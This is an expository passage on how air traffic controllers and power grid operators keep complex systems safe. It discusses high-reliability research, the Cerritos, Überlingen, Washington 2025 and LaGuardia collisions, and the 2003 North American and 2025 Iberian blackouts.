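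The last barrier is the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) that airliners carry. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, devices that reply with the aircraft's code and, on most aircraft, its altitude. If another aircraft is getting close, TCAS first gives a traffic advisory, which prompts the crew to look for it. If the danger grows, TCAS gives a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. American airliners did not have to carry TCAS until the early 1990s, so the controllers in the Berkeley study mostly worked without it.

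### Three modes of authority

The main finding of La Porte and Consolini's 1991 paper is that the same people can work in a centralized way at some times and a decentralized way at others. Perrow thought an organization could hardly be both at once. In the routine mode, controllers follow written procedures and supervisors assign positions and breaks, much as in any government office. When traffic builds up, the group moves into a high-tempo mode, in which skill and knowledge of the immediate problem count for more than rank. In a third mode, for emergencies, people carry out tasks from a rehearsed plan without stopping to discuss it.

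Their example of the high-tempo mode is a sector that becomes very busy. Colleagues with time to spare come to the controller's display without being asked, to watch for aircraft the controller may have missed and point them out. The controller still gives the instructions. A supervisor may join the group, but as another helper. When the traffic thins out, everyone returns to their own work, and an outsider who arrived ten minutes later would see only the routine organization.

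A change of wind can put a whole control room into this mode. Aircraft take off and land into the wind, and the airports around San Francisco Bay are so close together that their arrival and departure paths interlock. When the wind shifts far enough, controllers have to reverse the traffic across the area while many aircraft are already on their way to the old runways. La Porte and Consolini describe controllers conferring around the displays to work out how to do this. No supervisor could work it out alone and pass it down in time, because each controller knows things about their own aircraft that the others do not.

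This is a better answer to Perrow than the carrier sailor's power to stop operations, because aircraft in the air cannot stop and controllers usually have to keep working through the problem. But nobody orders the change of mode. It depends on someone noticing that a colleague is in difficulty and on people being free to help. La Porte and Consolini described cases in which the change worked, but did not count the times it failed to happen.

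### What the record left out

La Porte and Consolini reported that over five years there were more than 75 million aircraft handlings a year, or about 375 million in total, with no midair collision between two aircraft that were both under positive radar control. Under positive control, a controller has each aircraft on radar and is responsible for keeping it clear of the others. One flight produces several handlings as it passes between facilities, so the number of flights was much smaller.

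The wording leaves out several other kinds of accident, including collisions on the ground and collisions with aircraft that no controller was handling. In February 1991, a controller at Los Angeles cleared a Boeing 737 to land on a runway where she had told a commuter aircraft to wait, and 35 people died in the collision.

One of these happened at Cerritos, a suburb of Los Angeles, on 31 August 1986, while the Berkeley project was getting under way. An Aeroméxico DC-9 was descending towards Los Angeles under radar control. A small Piper carrying three people had strayed into the restricted airspace around the airport without permission. Its transponder did not report altitude. The approach controller was dealing with another private aircraft that had also entered without permission, and did not know the Piper was a threat. The Piper and the DC-9 collided, killing all 67 people aboard the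 two aircraft and 15 on the ground.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, mainly blamed limits in the air traffic control system's procedures and automatic safeguards. La Porte and Consolini's wording excludes Cerritos because only one of the two aircraft was under control. This is a reasonable way to measure how well controllers separate the aircraft they are responsible for, but as a measure of passenger safety it omits the 64 people on an airliner that was doing what its controller expected. Congress afterwards required TCAS on airliners, and the FAA required altitude-reporting transponders around the busiest airports.

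On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner carrying many schoolchildren and a DHL cargo jet collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, while under the control of the same person. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. Skyguide, the Swiss company responsible for that airspace, tolerated a practice in which one of the two night controllers rested while the other did both jobs. Technicians working on the equipment that night had taken the main telephone line out of service, and the controller's display was no longer showing warnings of conflicts. German controllers saw the conflict on their own equipment and tried for about two minutes to telephone the controller in Zurich, but could not get through.

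The Zurich controller had been busy at another workstation with a late arrival. He noticed the danger less than a minute before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later TCAS told them to climb and told the cargo crew to descend. The Russians followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They would probably have missed each other if both crews had acted on the controller's instruction or both had acted on TCAS's. This is close to Perrow's idea of a system accident, since TCAS, which engineers had added as a last barrier, interacted with the barrier before it, the controller.

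In January 2001, before Überlingen, two Japan Airlines jets had already narrowly missed each other when one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. At the time of Überlingen, international rules were still not clear enough about which instruction a crew should obey. They now require pilots to follow TCAS. Überlingen does not contradict the Berkeley figure, which covers five years in the United States, but it shows that positive control of both aircraft is not enough by itself to prevent a collision.

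### The Washington collision of 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet carrying 64 people, was approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington. An Army Black Hawk helicopter with a crew of three was flying south along the Potomac River, on a published route that passed under the approach to one of the runways. They collided about 278 feet above sea level, killing everyone aboard both aircraft. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) describes it as the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001. The fullest account is *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, in which the board's chair, Homendy (2026), gave Congress the final report's whole analysis.

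One tower controller was handling both the airplanes and the helicopters, a total of twelve aircraft by the last two minutes. To make room for departures, he had asked the jet's crew to switch from runway 1, the main runway, to runway 33, which meant circling and crossing the river. He told the helicopter crew about the jet, but static cut out the word "circling". The helicopter's instructor pilot replied almost at once that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, in which a pilot takes over responsibility for staying clear of another aircraft, with no minimum distance. The controller agreed. Through night-vision goggles, the approaching airplanes looked like a cluster of lights on the horizon, and the investigators concluded that the pilot had probably picked out the wrong one.

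About 20 seconds before the collision, an automatic conflict alert sounded in the tower. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of that instruction. The instructor pilot again said he could see the jet. According to Homendy, the controller should have warned both crews and told them where to turn or whether to climb. On the jet, TCAS gave a traffic advisory at about the same time, but no instruction to climb, because its designers had suppressed such instructions below 900 feet, where they would often have been false alarms.

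The seemingly separate barriers between the two aircraft depended on one another. The pilot's mistaken sighting removed the need for the usual radar spacing of a mile and a half or 500 feet. When the alert sounded, the controller checked it against the same mistaken sighting. The jet's crew could hear the controller approve visual separation, which may have reassured them too. This was a common-cause failure, like a wrong aircraft identification on a carrier.

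The alert was also a weak warning, because controllers could not tell from the signal which alerts were serious. In the half hour before the collision, conflict alerts were audible behind 18 of the controller's radio calls. Homendy cites earlier research estimating that 81 to 87 per cent of such alerts are a nuisance.

The accident also shows a weakness in the high-tempo mode. Four controllers and a supervisor were working in the tower, which the board found was enough to staff the helicopter position separately. Ten or fifteen minutes earlier, the controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" and thought of asking for this, but then a helicopter left the area. His assistant was writing down helicopter details when the alert sounded. The supervisor, who had worked other positions earlier, had been supervising for more than two hours without a break and did not notice the traffic growing. Nobody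 came over to help watch the traffic, although others in the room could have.

Both aircraft in the collision were on the controller's radar and talking to him, and he had cleared them to be where they were. Responsibility for separation had passed from him to a pilot, so a strict reader could still say that the collision falls outside La Porte and Consolini's wording. But excluding every aircraft whose pilot has accepted visual separation would remove some of the tightest traffic that controllers handle from the record. Controllers at this airport used visual separation every day because they could not otherwise fit so many helicopters and airplanes into the same space.

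### Four sets of warnings

The near misses at Washington were recorded in several places, while the corrected setting errors on carriers went unrecorded. The counts below come from Homendy.

| Data | Period | Events near Reagan National |
|---|---|---|
| Radar tracks on two helicopter routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 encounters with airplanes within 1,000 feet, 348 of them within 500 feet |
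| Automatic detection of risky events | October 2021 to December 2024 | On average 390 a month in which a helicopter and an airplane came within one nautical mile and 400 feet of height |
| TCAS instructions to climb or descend | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month within ten nautical miles |
| Voluntary reports by airline pilots | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 that mentioned close calls with helicopters |

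The first count has a small discrepancy, because Homendy's monthly averages of 65.6 encounters within 1,000 feet and 5.6 within 500 would fit about 62 months of data, not the 86 in the stated period. Over 86 months the averages would be about 47 and 4. Not every event in the table was a near miss. Many of the encounters, especially the 390 a month, must have involved pilots who could see each other and were separating themselves as the rules allowed. A search for losses of separation would have missed most of them, because no minimum distance applied under visual separation.

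The route left almost no room for error. A helicopter flying over the east bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal approach to runway 33. The altimeters in this type of helicopter could read 100 feet too low and still meet their specifications. Investigators found that 260 of 523 flights along the relevant stretch had gone above the limit at some point.

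After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving the route or removing that section, and they repeated the proposal in later years. They also asked the FAA to mark the worst places on the helicopter chart as "hotspots". The FAA refused, saying that hotspots are for movements on the ground. In 2023, approach controllers asked for fewer arrivals per hour, but the request never reached higher levels because, their manager said, it was "too political". Equipment for spacing out arrivals had been in place for at least ten years, but no one had switched it on.

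The FAA has less excuse than the nuclear regulators whom Perrow defended after Three Mile Island. In their proposals, the controllers named the place, gave the reason and suggested a remedy. But the agency's reviewers of automatic reports mostly checked whether someone had broken a rule. They went through 874 reports from the area between June 2022 and May 2025 and classified none as a near midair collision. Before the accident, nobody at the FAA had used the radar data to count close encounters around the airport. The Army did not collect flight data from its helicopters, and its pilots had filed no reports of near midair collisions in the area.

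The board made 74 findings and 50 recommendations. According to AINonline's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026), its statement of the probable cause begins with the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach path. Homendy also reports a finding that FAA managers had eroded the safety culture, the shared beliefs and habits that govern how people in an organization treat hazards. The evidence for this is mixed. Some employees feared retaliation and would talk only if they were about to retire or had already left. But controllers had filed some 520 safety reports about the airport since 2011 and said they felt comfortable doing so. Reporting seems to have worked fairly well at Washington, and the failure came after the reports arrived.

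### How controllers absorb other people's failures

The tower's operations manager told the investigators that controllers there would "just make it work". The sociologist Diane Vaughan had described this habit on a larger scale in *Dead Reckoning* (2021). She did most of her fieldwork in 2000 and 2001 at four facilities in New England: Boston's center, approach control and airport tower, and a smaller tower nearby. The title is a navigator's term for working out a position from speed, direction and time, which controllers do in their heads for every aircraft they watch.

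Vaughan found that many of the problems controllers faced came from budgets, staffing policies and technology decisions made far from the control room. New equipment might not suit the work well because its designers had pictured the job differently. Controllers coped by working around faults, changing how they divided the work and teaching one another what they had learned. On 11 September 2001, when the government ordered every civil aircraft to land, they guided some 4,500 down in a few hours without a collision, though nobody had ever rehearsed an operation on that scale.

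Her account supports the Berkeley group's high opinion of controllers' skill. It also suggests that this skill can hide a danger, because when controllers fix a problem, managers see a day without accidents and have little reason to look for what caused the problem. At Washington, approach control delivered arrivals closer together than the agreed four miles about 40 per cent of the time. Tower controllers coped by sending jets to runway 33 and letting helicopter pilots keep their own distance from other aircraft. Both practices kept traffic moving for years, and both were in use when the collision happened.

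In her earlier book on the Challenger disaster, Vaughan used "normalization of deviance" to describe how people come to accept a departure from the rules when nothing bad follows. The board applied the phrase to Washington, where some helicopter pilots had become used to reporting distant traffic in sight before they had found it. This is hard to distinguish from the resourcefulness that Vaughan admired in controllers. Both are ways of coping with a system that does not quite work, and they can look the same at the time. Her study of controllers covers only four facilities, and such fieldwork cannot measure how often a repair creates a new risk.

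### Shortages, outages and the LaGuardia collision

Controllers can compensate for failures only if facilities have enough staff. In 2023, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that 20 of 26 critical facilities had fewer than 85 per cent of the controllers they needed. Their equipment is also old. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2024 that the FAA had rated 51 of its 138 air traffic control systems as unsustainable and another 54 as potentially unsustainable.

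Both problems affected Newark in April 2025. To ease a shortage of controllers in New York, the FAA had moved the job of guiding Newark's traffic to Philadelphia the year before, but much of the radar data still came over lines from New York. On 28 April the controllers in Philadelphia lost radar and radio for up to about 90 seconds. No aircraft collided, and the FAA then cut flights into the airport. Slowing traffic is the system's standard response to lost capacity. It worked here, though it caused long delays, but it could not have helped the aircraft already in the air during the outage.

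The most serious American accident of 2026 involving air traffic control happened on the ground. Late on 22 March, an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck that was crossing the runway, and both pilots died. CNN's *Firefighter heard ‘stop stop stop’ before deadly LaGuardia collision* gives the sequence from the NTSB's preliminary report. A controller cleared the jet to land, then almost two minutes later told a convoy of fire trucks to cross the same runway, when the jet was half a mile away and 130 feet up. The red stop lights in the pavement ahead of the leading truck were still on. The controller then shouted "stop stop stop", but one firefighter did not realize the first call was for them until he saw the jet.

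Two controllers were on duty, the usual number for a night shift. The FAA had made two the minimum in 2018, after several controllers fell asleep while working alone, according to AP's *Seconds before LaGuardia crash, controller cleared the fire truck to cross* (2026). But delays had pushed the number of flights after 10 p.m. to more than double the schedule. The fire trucks were heading to another airliner with a strange smell in its cabin, and one controller was coordinating the response. The other was handling both the runway and the vehicles. He had about 18 years of experience and had started his shift less than an hour earlier. In La Porte and Consolini's terms, the tower had a high-tempo load and an emergency at the same time, with no spare controller to act as extra eyes.

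LaGuardia was not especially short of staff. KIOS's *An air traffic controller was juggling extra roles* (2026) reports that it had 33 controllers against a target of 37, with seven more in training. The Washington tower did not lack staff on the night of its collision either. In both cases, how many controllers were working at the busiest moment and what they were working on mattered more than the total number of staff.

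The airport also had a surface radar system that should have warned of the conflict. It gave no alarm because the trucks had no transponders, and it could not track them individually while they moved so close together. In May 2025, the FAA had urged airports to fit transponders to such vehicles. When the preliminary report came out, the agency that runs LaGuardia had not changed the equipment, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Communication failures played role in deadly crash at LaGuardia, NTSB says*.

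In August the FAA concluded that two other controllers had left work an hour early that night (ABC7, *2 air traffic controllers left early*, 2026), and it moved to fire them (Ryan, *FAA Moves To Fire LaGuardia Controllers*, 2026). It is not yet clear whether their absence affected the collision. According to CNN's account of the preliminary report, the number of controllers on duty matched the schedule, and such investigations usually take about a year. Homendy had warned reporters in the first days against blaming individuals, saying, "We rarely, if ever, investigate a major accident where it was one failure."

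## How do grid operators keep the power on, and why do large blackouts still happen?

Grid operators can delay even less than air traffic controllers, because power stations have to produce electricity at almost the same moment as customers use it. Brown (2018) says in *Keeping the Lights On* that this makes a power grid tightly coupled under Perrow's definition, since storing electricity is rarely worth the cost. Batteries have become cheaper since she wrote, but on most grids they can still replace only a small share of the supply.

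Operators can tell from the grid's frequency whether supply matches demand. All the large generators on a connected grid turn in step, at a speed that produces 60 cycles of alternating current per second in North America and 50 in Europe. If customers use more power than the stations supply, the extra energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Automatic controls raise the output of some stations within seconds, and operators call on others over the next few minutes. If the frequency keeps falling, automatic switches cut off whole districts to save the rest of the grid. Engineers call this load shedding.

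Even when supply matches demand, the grid can be in danger, because each line can safely carry only so much power. Power divides among all the available paths, so operators cannot simply choose which line it takes. When one line fails, its share moves to the others at once. A line that carries too much current heats up, stretches and sags. If it comes too close to a tree, current jumps to the ground, and a protective relay (an automatic switch) disconnects the line.

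### The N-1 criterion

The main defense against a chain of such failures is the N-1 criterion, which requires a power grid to keep working after it loses any single major component. Suppose three identical lines carry power to a city, and each can safely carry 100 megawatts (MW).

| City's demand | Each line carries | After one line fails | After two lines fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 MW | 60 MW | 90 MW | 180 MW (overloaded) |
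| 240 MW | 80 MW | 120 MW (overloaded) | 240 MW (overloaded) |

At 240 MW, every line is well within its limit, but the arrangement breaks the N-1 criterion. If one line fails, the other two are overloaded, one of them soon fails too, and the last cannot carry the city's whole supply. The three lines can carry at most 200 MW under the criterion, so a third of their capacity has to stay unused.

At 180 MW, the city keeps its power after the first failure, but the grid no longer meets the criterion, because a second failure would put 180 MW on one line. Operators then have to reduce the flow to 100 MW before a second failure happens, and in 2003 the North American rules gave them 30 minutes to do it. They can start power stations inside the city or, if there are none, cut off some customers. The criterion therefore protects a grid only if failures come one at a time and operators notice each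 one.

### Pacific Gas and Electric and Diablo Canyon

When the Berkeley group arrived in the 1980s, Pacific Gas and Electric was a regulated monopoly that owned power stations, high-voltage lines and local wires across much of northern and central California. Its grid is the least documented of the three cases. The researchers published full accounts of the other two, but wrote about the grid mostly in working papers and in comparisons with them.

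Roberts, drawing on a 2011 review by Chrysanthi Lekka, lists five features that the original research found in the three organizations. Most, such as redundancy and continuous training, are familiar from carriers and air traffic control. A less familiar one is that managers left operating decisions to others and stepped in only when something was about to go wrong. But every example the list takes from the original cases is about a carrier. Grid operators may well have worked the same way, but no published evidence on them is as detailed as the evidence on carriers' arresting gear.

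The political scientist Paul Schulman did fieldwork for the group at the company's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon, on the coast near San Luis Obispo. His main account is "The Negotiated Order of Organizational Reliability" (1993). The plant had many written procedures, and managers expected staff to follow them closely, but Schulman found that people there did not believe the procedures covered everything the plant could do. Operators, maintenance workers and engineers understood the plant in different ways, and several departments usually had to agree on a significant decision.

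Schulman called this spread of views "conceptual slack", a kind of redundancy in thinking. If one department misunderstands a problem, another may have a better explanation. At Three Mile Island, the operators kept to one wrong explanation until someone else arrived with a different one. Roberts also cites Schulman's point that such an organization cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more output, as an ordinary business might.

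Negotiation takes time, however. A nuclear plant can shut down while its departments argue and let other power stations supply its customers, but a grid has to keep running. The plant's two reactors had also begun commercial operation only in 1985 and 1986, so Schulman could not show that the careful work he described had prevented accidents over a long period. Bourrier later studied four nuclear plants, including Diablo Canyon, and found that informal departures from procedure were common at some and rare at others. She attributes the difference to how each plant organized its work. Her study supports Schulman's interest in organization, but it does not measure safety either.

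Schulman and the policy analyst Emery Roe later argued that "reliable" means different things in different industries. In Roberts's summary, some events, such as a release of radiation, must never happen. Others, such as power outages, cannot always be avoided, and a reliable organization recovers from them quickly. On this view, Pacific Gas and Electric had to meet one standard at its reactors and another on its grid, long before the gas explosion and wildfires that damaged its reputation.

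### California's grid after the market opened

In 1998, California opened its electricity market to competition. Pacific Gas and Electric and the state's other large private utilities sold many of their power stations and handed control of the high-voltage lines to a new body, the California Independent System Operator, which had to balance supply and demand but owned no power stations.

Roe and Schulman began studying the control room of California's new grid operator in 2001, during the state's electricity crisis. Wholesale prices had soared, partly because some energy companies were manipulating the market, and Pacific Gas and Electric filed for bankruptcy that April. The Berkeley group had described organizations that worked hard to keep their surroundings predictable. The grid operator had little chance of doing so, because it depended on companies it did not control and on market rules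 that kept changing.

In their 2008 book *High Reliability Management*, Roe and Schulman argued that the control-room staff kept the power on by adjusting in real time. How they adjusted depended on how quickly and unpredictably the state of the grid was changing (volatility) and how many options they had for balancing supply and demand. Combining these two conditions gives four performance modes.

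| | Many options | Few options |
|---|---|---|
| **Low volatility** | Just-in-case: reserves are ample and operators mostly monitor the grid | Just-this-way: operators impose one remedy by command, such as rolling blackouts |
| **High volatility** | Just-in-time: operators keep finding new combinations of supply to meet each change | Just-for-now: operators patch one problem at a time, and a patch may cause the next problem |

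For example, operators may start a mild morning in just-in-case mode, with spare power stations ready to run. If the afternoon turns hot and a large station fails, they move into just-in-time mode, phoning generating companies and arranging imports from neighboring states. If the imports run out while demand is still climbing, they enter just-for-now mode. They might get through the next hour by postponing a repair or running a station harder than usual, but doing so leaves them fewer options afterward.

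Grid operators' last resort is to declare an emergency and order rolling blackouts, in which one district after another loses power for an hour or so. This puts them in just-this-way mode, in which the grid is more predictable because they have cut demand to fit the supply. Operators use rolling blackouts to prevent a much larger, uncontrolled one, although customers see them as a failure. They ordered rolling blackouts on six days in 2001, and the grid as a whole did not collapse.

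La Porte and Consolini had also described people changing how they worked as the pressure rose. Roe and Schulman add that even an excellent team can only choose whom to cut off if it has no spare power stations and no imports. They also worried that the market's designers were relying on the control room to make up for the market's faults. Staff could work in just-for-now mode for a while, but not as the normal way of running a grid.

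The study is strong on how operators think and work, but it covers one control room during an unusual period. It had no similar grid with less skilled operators for comparison, so it is hard to say how much the operators helped California avoid a grid collapse.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Two years later, operators in Ohio lost track of their grid's condition on an ordinary summer afternoon. The sequence of events below comes from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

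The regional body that monitored grids across the Midwest used a computer program to estimate the flows on every line and test whether the grid could survive the next failure. Shortly after noon, the program began giving wrong results because of faulty data. An analyst fixed the problem but forgot to restart the automatic checks before going to lunch. Another data problem followed, and the program did not work properly again until about 16:04.

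At 13:31, a generator near Cleveland shut down. The grid could cope, but lines into the area now had to carry more power. At 14:14, a software fault stopped the alarms in the control room of FirstEnergy, the local utility. Its operators did not know this and took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. The company's computer staff learned that servers had crashed but did not tell the operators. When a neighboring utility telephoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, a FirstEnergy operator found no alarm for it and discounted the call.

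Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's large lines sagged into trees and disconnected. They were carrying about 44, 88 and 93 per cent of their rated capacity, so none was overloaded, but the trees had grown too tall. The grid met the N-1 criterion until the first line failed, but not afterwards. The second line failed 27 minutes later, and the operators did nothing before then because they did not know that a line was out.

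As smaller lines overloaded and failed, more power shifted to another large line, Sammis-Star. At 16:05:57, a relay disconnected that line after detecting high current and low voltage, the same combination that a distant short circuit produces. Power then began to surge through Michigan, Ontario and New York along other routes to the customers around Lake Erie. By 16:13, more than 500 generating units had shut down. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people and cut 61,800 MW of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

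The investigators estimated that operators could have prevented the blackout by cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star failed. The blackout eventually cut off about forty times as much. Operators can adjust in real time only if their information is up to date, and nothing on these operators' screens had changed. So, in Roe and Schulman's terms, they behaved as if they were still in just-in-case mode when they needed to switch to just-this-way mode.

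Perrow's theory explains some of the 2003 blackout well. A forgotten switch, a software fault and a relay that could not distinguish an overload from a distant short circuit combined in a way nobody had planned for. But the task force also blamed FirstEnergy for not trimming its trees, an ordinary and avoidable mistake. That neglect disabled three lines in 36 minutes, a common-cause failure that exceeded the N-1 criterion, which protects against the loss of only one.

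### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The 2003 blackout began when lines failed and the remaining lines carried too much power, whereas the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal began with voltage that was too high. It was the first in Europe that began this way and the continent's most severe in over 20 years, according to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. The panel's 49 members included regulators. Experts from two unaffected grid operators led the panel, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

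Voltage depends largely on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Voltage rises where the grid produces more reactive power than the equipment absorbs. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, and generators and shunt reactors can absorb it. Shunt reactors are large coils that operators connect when voltage is too high.

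POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that power swung back and forth across the European grid twice that day, from 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators in Spain and France stopped the swings with agreed measures: they reduced exports from Spain and reconnected lines inside Spain. This left Spanish lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because voltage had dipped during the swings. Staff had to switch the reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected.

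The voltage was still within its permitted range then. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants in Spain reduced their output by about 500 MW. Most of these plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the electricity they produced, so they absorbed less just as the voltage was rising. Some small rooftop solar systems probably disconnected too, which increased demand on the rest of the grid but also left the high-voltage lines more lightly loaded.

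At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, which cut off 355 MW of generation. At 12:33:16, plants near Badajoz producing 727 MW disconnected, and another 928 MW followed within about two seconds. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later the alternating-current lines to France disconnected.

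Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because it is meant for a shortage of power and the problem was high voltage. Cutting off customers leaves lines more lightly loaded, which tends to push voltage up further. The power that European grid operators keep in reserve for the sudden loss of power stations could not bring down the voltage either, although at about 3,000 MW it exceeded the roughly 2,500 MW that Spain had lost by then.

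Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, the entire load of both mainland systems. POWER reports that more than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 hours in parts of Spain.

Several rules and settings had left little room for error. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, while Portugal allowed 420, so Spanish voltage could be within its limit and still close to the level at which generators disconnect. Some plants disconnected earlier than they should have. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the grid operator had asked for, and ENTSO-E's panel noted that they faced no financial consequence. pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) adds that operators could not see in real time the gap between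 the reactive power they needed and what generators were supplying. The panel could not explain every disconnection because some plant owners had kept no records of faults.

This blackout is a better example of a system accident than the 2003 blackout. The operators helped cause one problem by solving another, and the last automatic defense was the wrong one for the failure. The blackout also shows a limit to what Roe and Schulman's account can explain, because synchronism was lost 22 seconds after the disconnection near Granada, too soon for a control room to discuss a problem or telephone anyone.

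But operators had the whole morning to prepare, and people have since argued about whether they should have done more. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports the view of Marina Serrano, who heads the association of Spain's large electricity companies. She said Red Eléctrica, the national grid operator, had run the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, the large spinning machines in conventional power stations that help to steady voltage. She also said weak voltage control had caused repeated warnings before April. Her members have a reason to blame the grid operator, since the panel had criticized some conventional power stations too. Damián Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout,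 says ENTSO-E report* (2026).

The panel did not assign legal blame, and said its recommended remedies were already technically possible. They include making renewable plants respond to voltage, reviewing the settings at which plants disconnect, and testing the power stations that restart a dead grid. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the regulator has since criticized the company's coordination and warned that nobody has ever fully tested the restoration process.

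### How common are very large blackouts?

Investigators usually study one blackout at a time, and each looks like an extraordinary coincidence. People often call such an event a "perfect storm", as The Citizen did in *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026). The physicists Benjamin Carreras and David Newman and the engineer Ian Dobson object to that phrase because very large blackouts, though rare, are to be expected in the long run.

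In *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) analyzed official reports of blackouts from 1984 to 2006. They found that, above a certain size, the probability of a blackout larger than x is roughly proportional to x^(−α). Measured by power lost, α was 1.02 for the western grid and 0.94 for the eastern one, or 0.98 and 0.82 with a more objective fitting method. With α = 1, blackouts above 10,000 MW are a tenth as common as those above 1,000 MW. Statisticians call this a heavy tail because the probability falls slowly as blackouts get larger.

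The authors worked out what the western data would imply over 200 years, if the pattern stayed the same.

| Power lost | Expected number of blackouts in 200 years |
|---|---|
| More than 100 MW | 810 |
| More than 500 MW | 441 |
| More than 1,000 MW | 243 |
| More than 5,000 MW | 45 |
| More than 10,000 MW | 18 |

The largest western blackout in 22 years of data, in August 1996, cut off 30,390 MW and 7.5 million customers. By one estimate, the West had about five blackouts above 100 MW a year, with a mean size of about 1,500 MW and a standard deviation of about 4,500 MW. If sizes followed a bell curve with those values, a blackout as large as the one in 1996 would happen about once in three billion years. An exponential distribution with the same mean falls off more slowly, but such a blackout would still happen only once in 100 million years.

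Large blackouts also do most of the damage. Carreras and colleagues defined risk as probability multiplied by cost, and assumed that cost grows with size to the power of 1.5 because large blackouts also last longer. On that assumption, blackouts above 1,000 MW carried more than ten times the risk of those between 100 and 1,000 MW, and they carried more than twice the risk even if cost was proportional to size. An operator could therefore handle everyday outages very well without reducing most of the risk.

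In *Large Blackouts in North America*, Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009) found strong support for the same pattern over the same period. They also found that large blackouts had not become less frequent, even after adjusting for growth in demand and population. Their records had gaps, including most of 1998, and reporting to the industry's own database was largely voluntary until 2007. They partly addressed this by leaving out small events, since a utility can hardly hide a very large blackout.

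### Can preventing small blackouts cause large ones?

*Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) proposed an explanation for the heavy tail. Demand for electricity grew by about 2 per cent a year, which slowly used up the grid's spare capacity. After each blackout, engineers strengthened the parts that had failed, but the load on other parts could keep rising. The paper suggested that rising demand and these upgrades together keep a grid close to the point where a small failure can spread a long way, although nobody intends this. Physicists call this self-organized criticality, and their standard example is a sandpile. As grains fall on it one by one, the pile stays just steep enough that the next grain can cause anything from a tiny slide to a large avalanche.

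This explanation implies that operators who are good at stopping small blackouts may make large ones more frequent. *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation* (Newman, Carreras and colleagues, 2011) simulated a grid whose demand grows and whose owners upgrade it after blackouts. In one version, operators could handle overloads that affected only a few lines. Small blackouts became rarer, but large ones could become more frequent. With fewer small blackouts to prompt upgrades, the grid ran with more of its lines near their limits, so any failure the operators didn't contain could spread further.

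If real grids behave like this, the staff whom Roe and Schulman admired may have kept the power on at the time but made the grid somewhat less reliable in later years. The air traffic controllers Vaughan studied similarly made up for faults, which left managers with no reason to correct them. But the grid result comes from a simulation, and it depends on how owners decide when to upgrade. A utility that treated near misses as seriously as blackouts could strengthen its grid without waiting for customers to lose power. According to the 2004 article, engineers do respond to near misses, though less intensely than to blackouts.

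Weron and Simonsen also questioned the sandpile explanation itself, arguing in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* (2005) that the times between blackouts did not fit it. Carreras and colleagues replied in 2016 that these times depend on storms and other triggers, while the theory concerns how far a failure spreads once it has started. This is a fair answer, but it means the timing of blackouts cannot confirm the theory either.

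The size of cities may explain the heavy tail more simply. A few cities are enormous and most are small, so blackouts that cut off cities would vary in size in much the same way. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) develops this idea mathematically and tests it on artificial networks and a model of the German grid. If it is right, we should still expect very large blackouts, but the heavy tail is no longer evidence that grids drift towards a critical point, or that preventing small blackouts makes large ones more likely.

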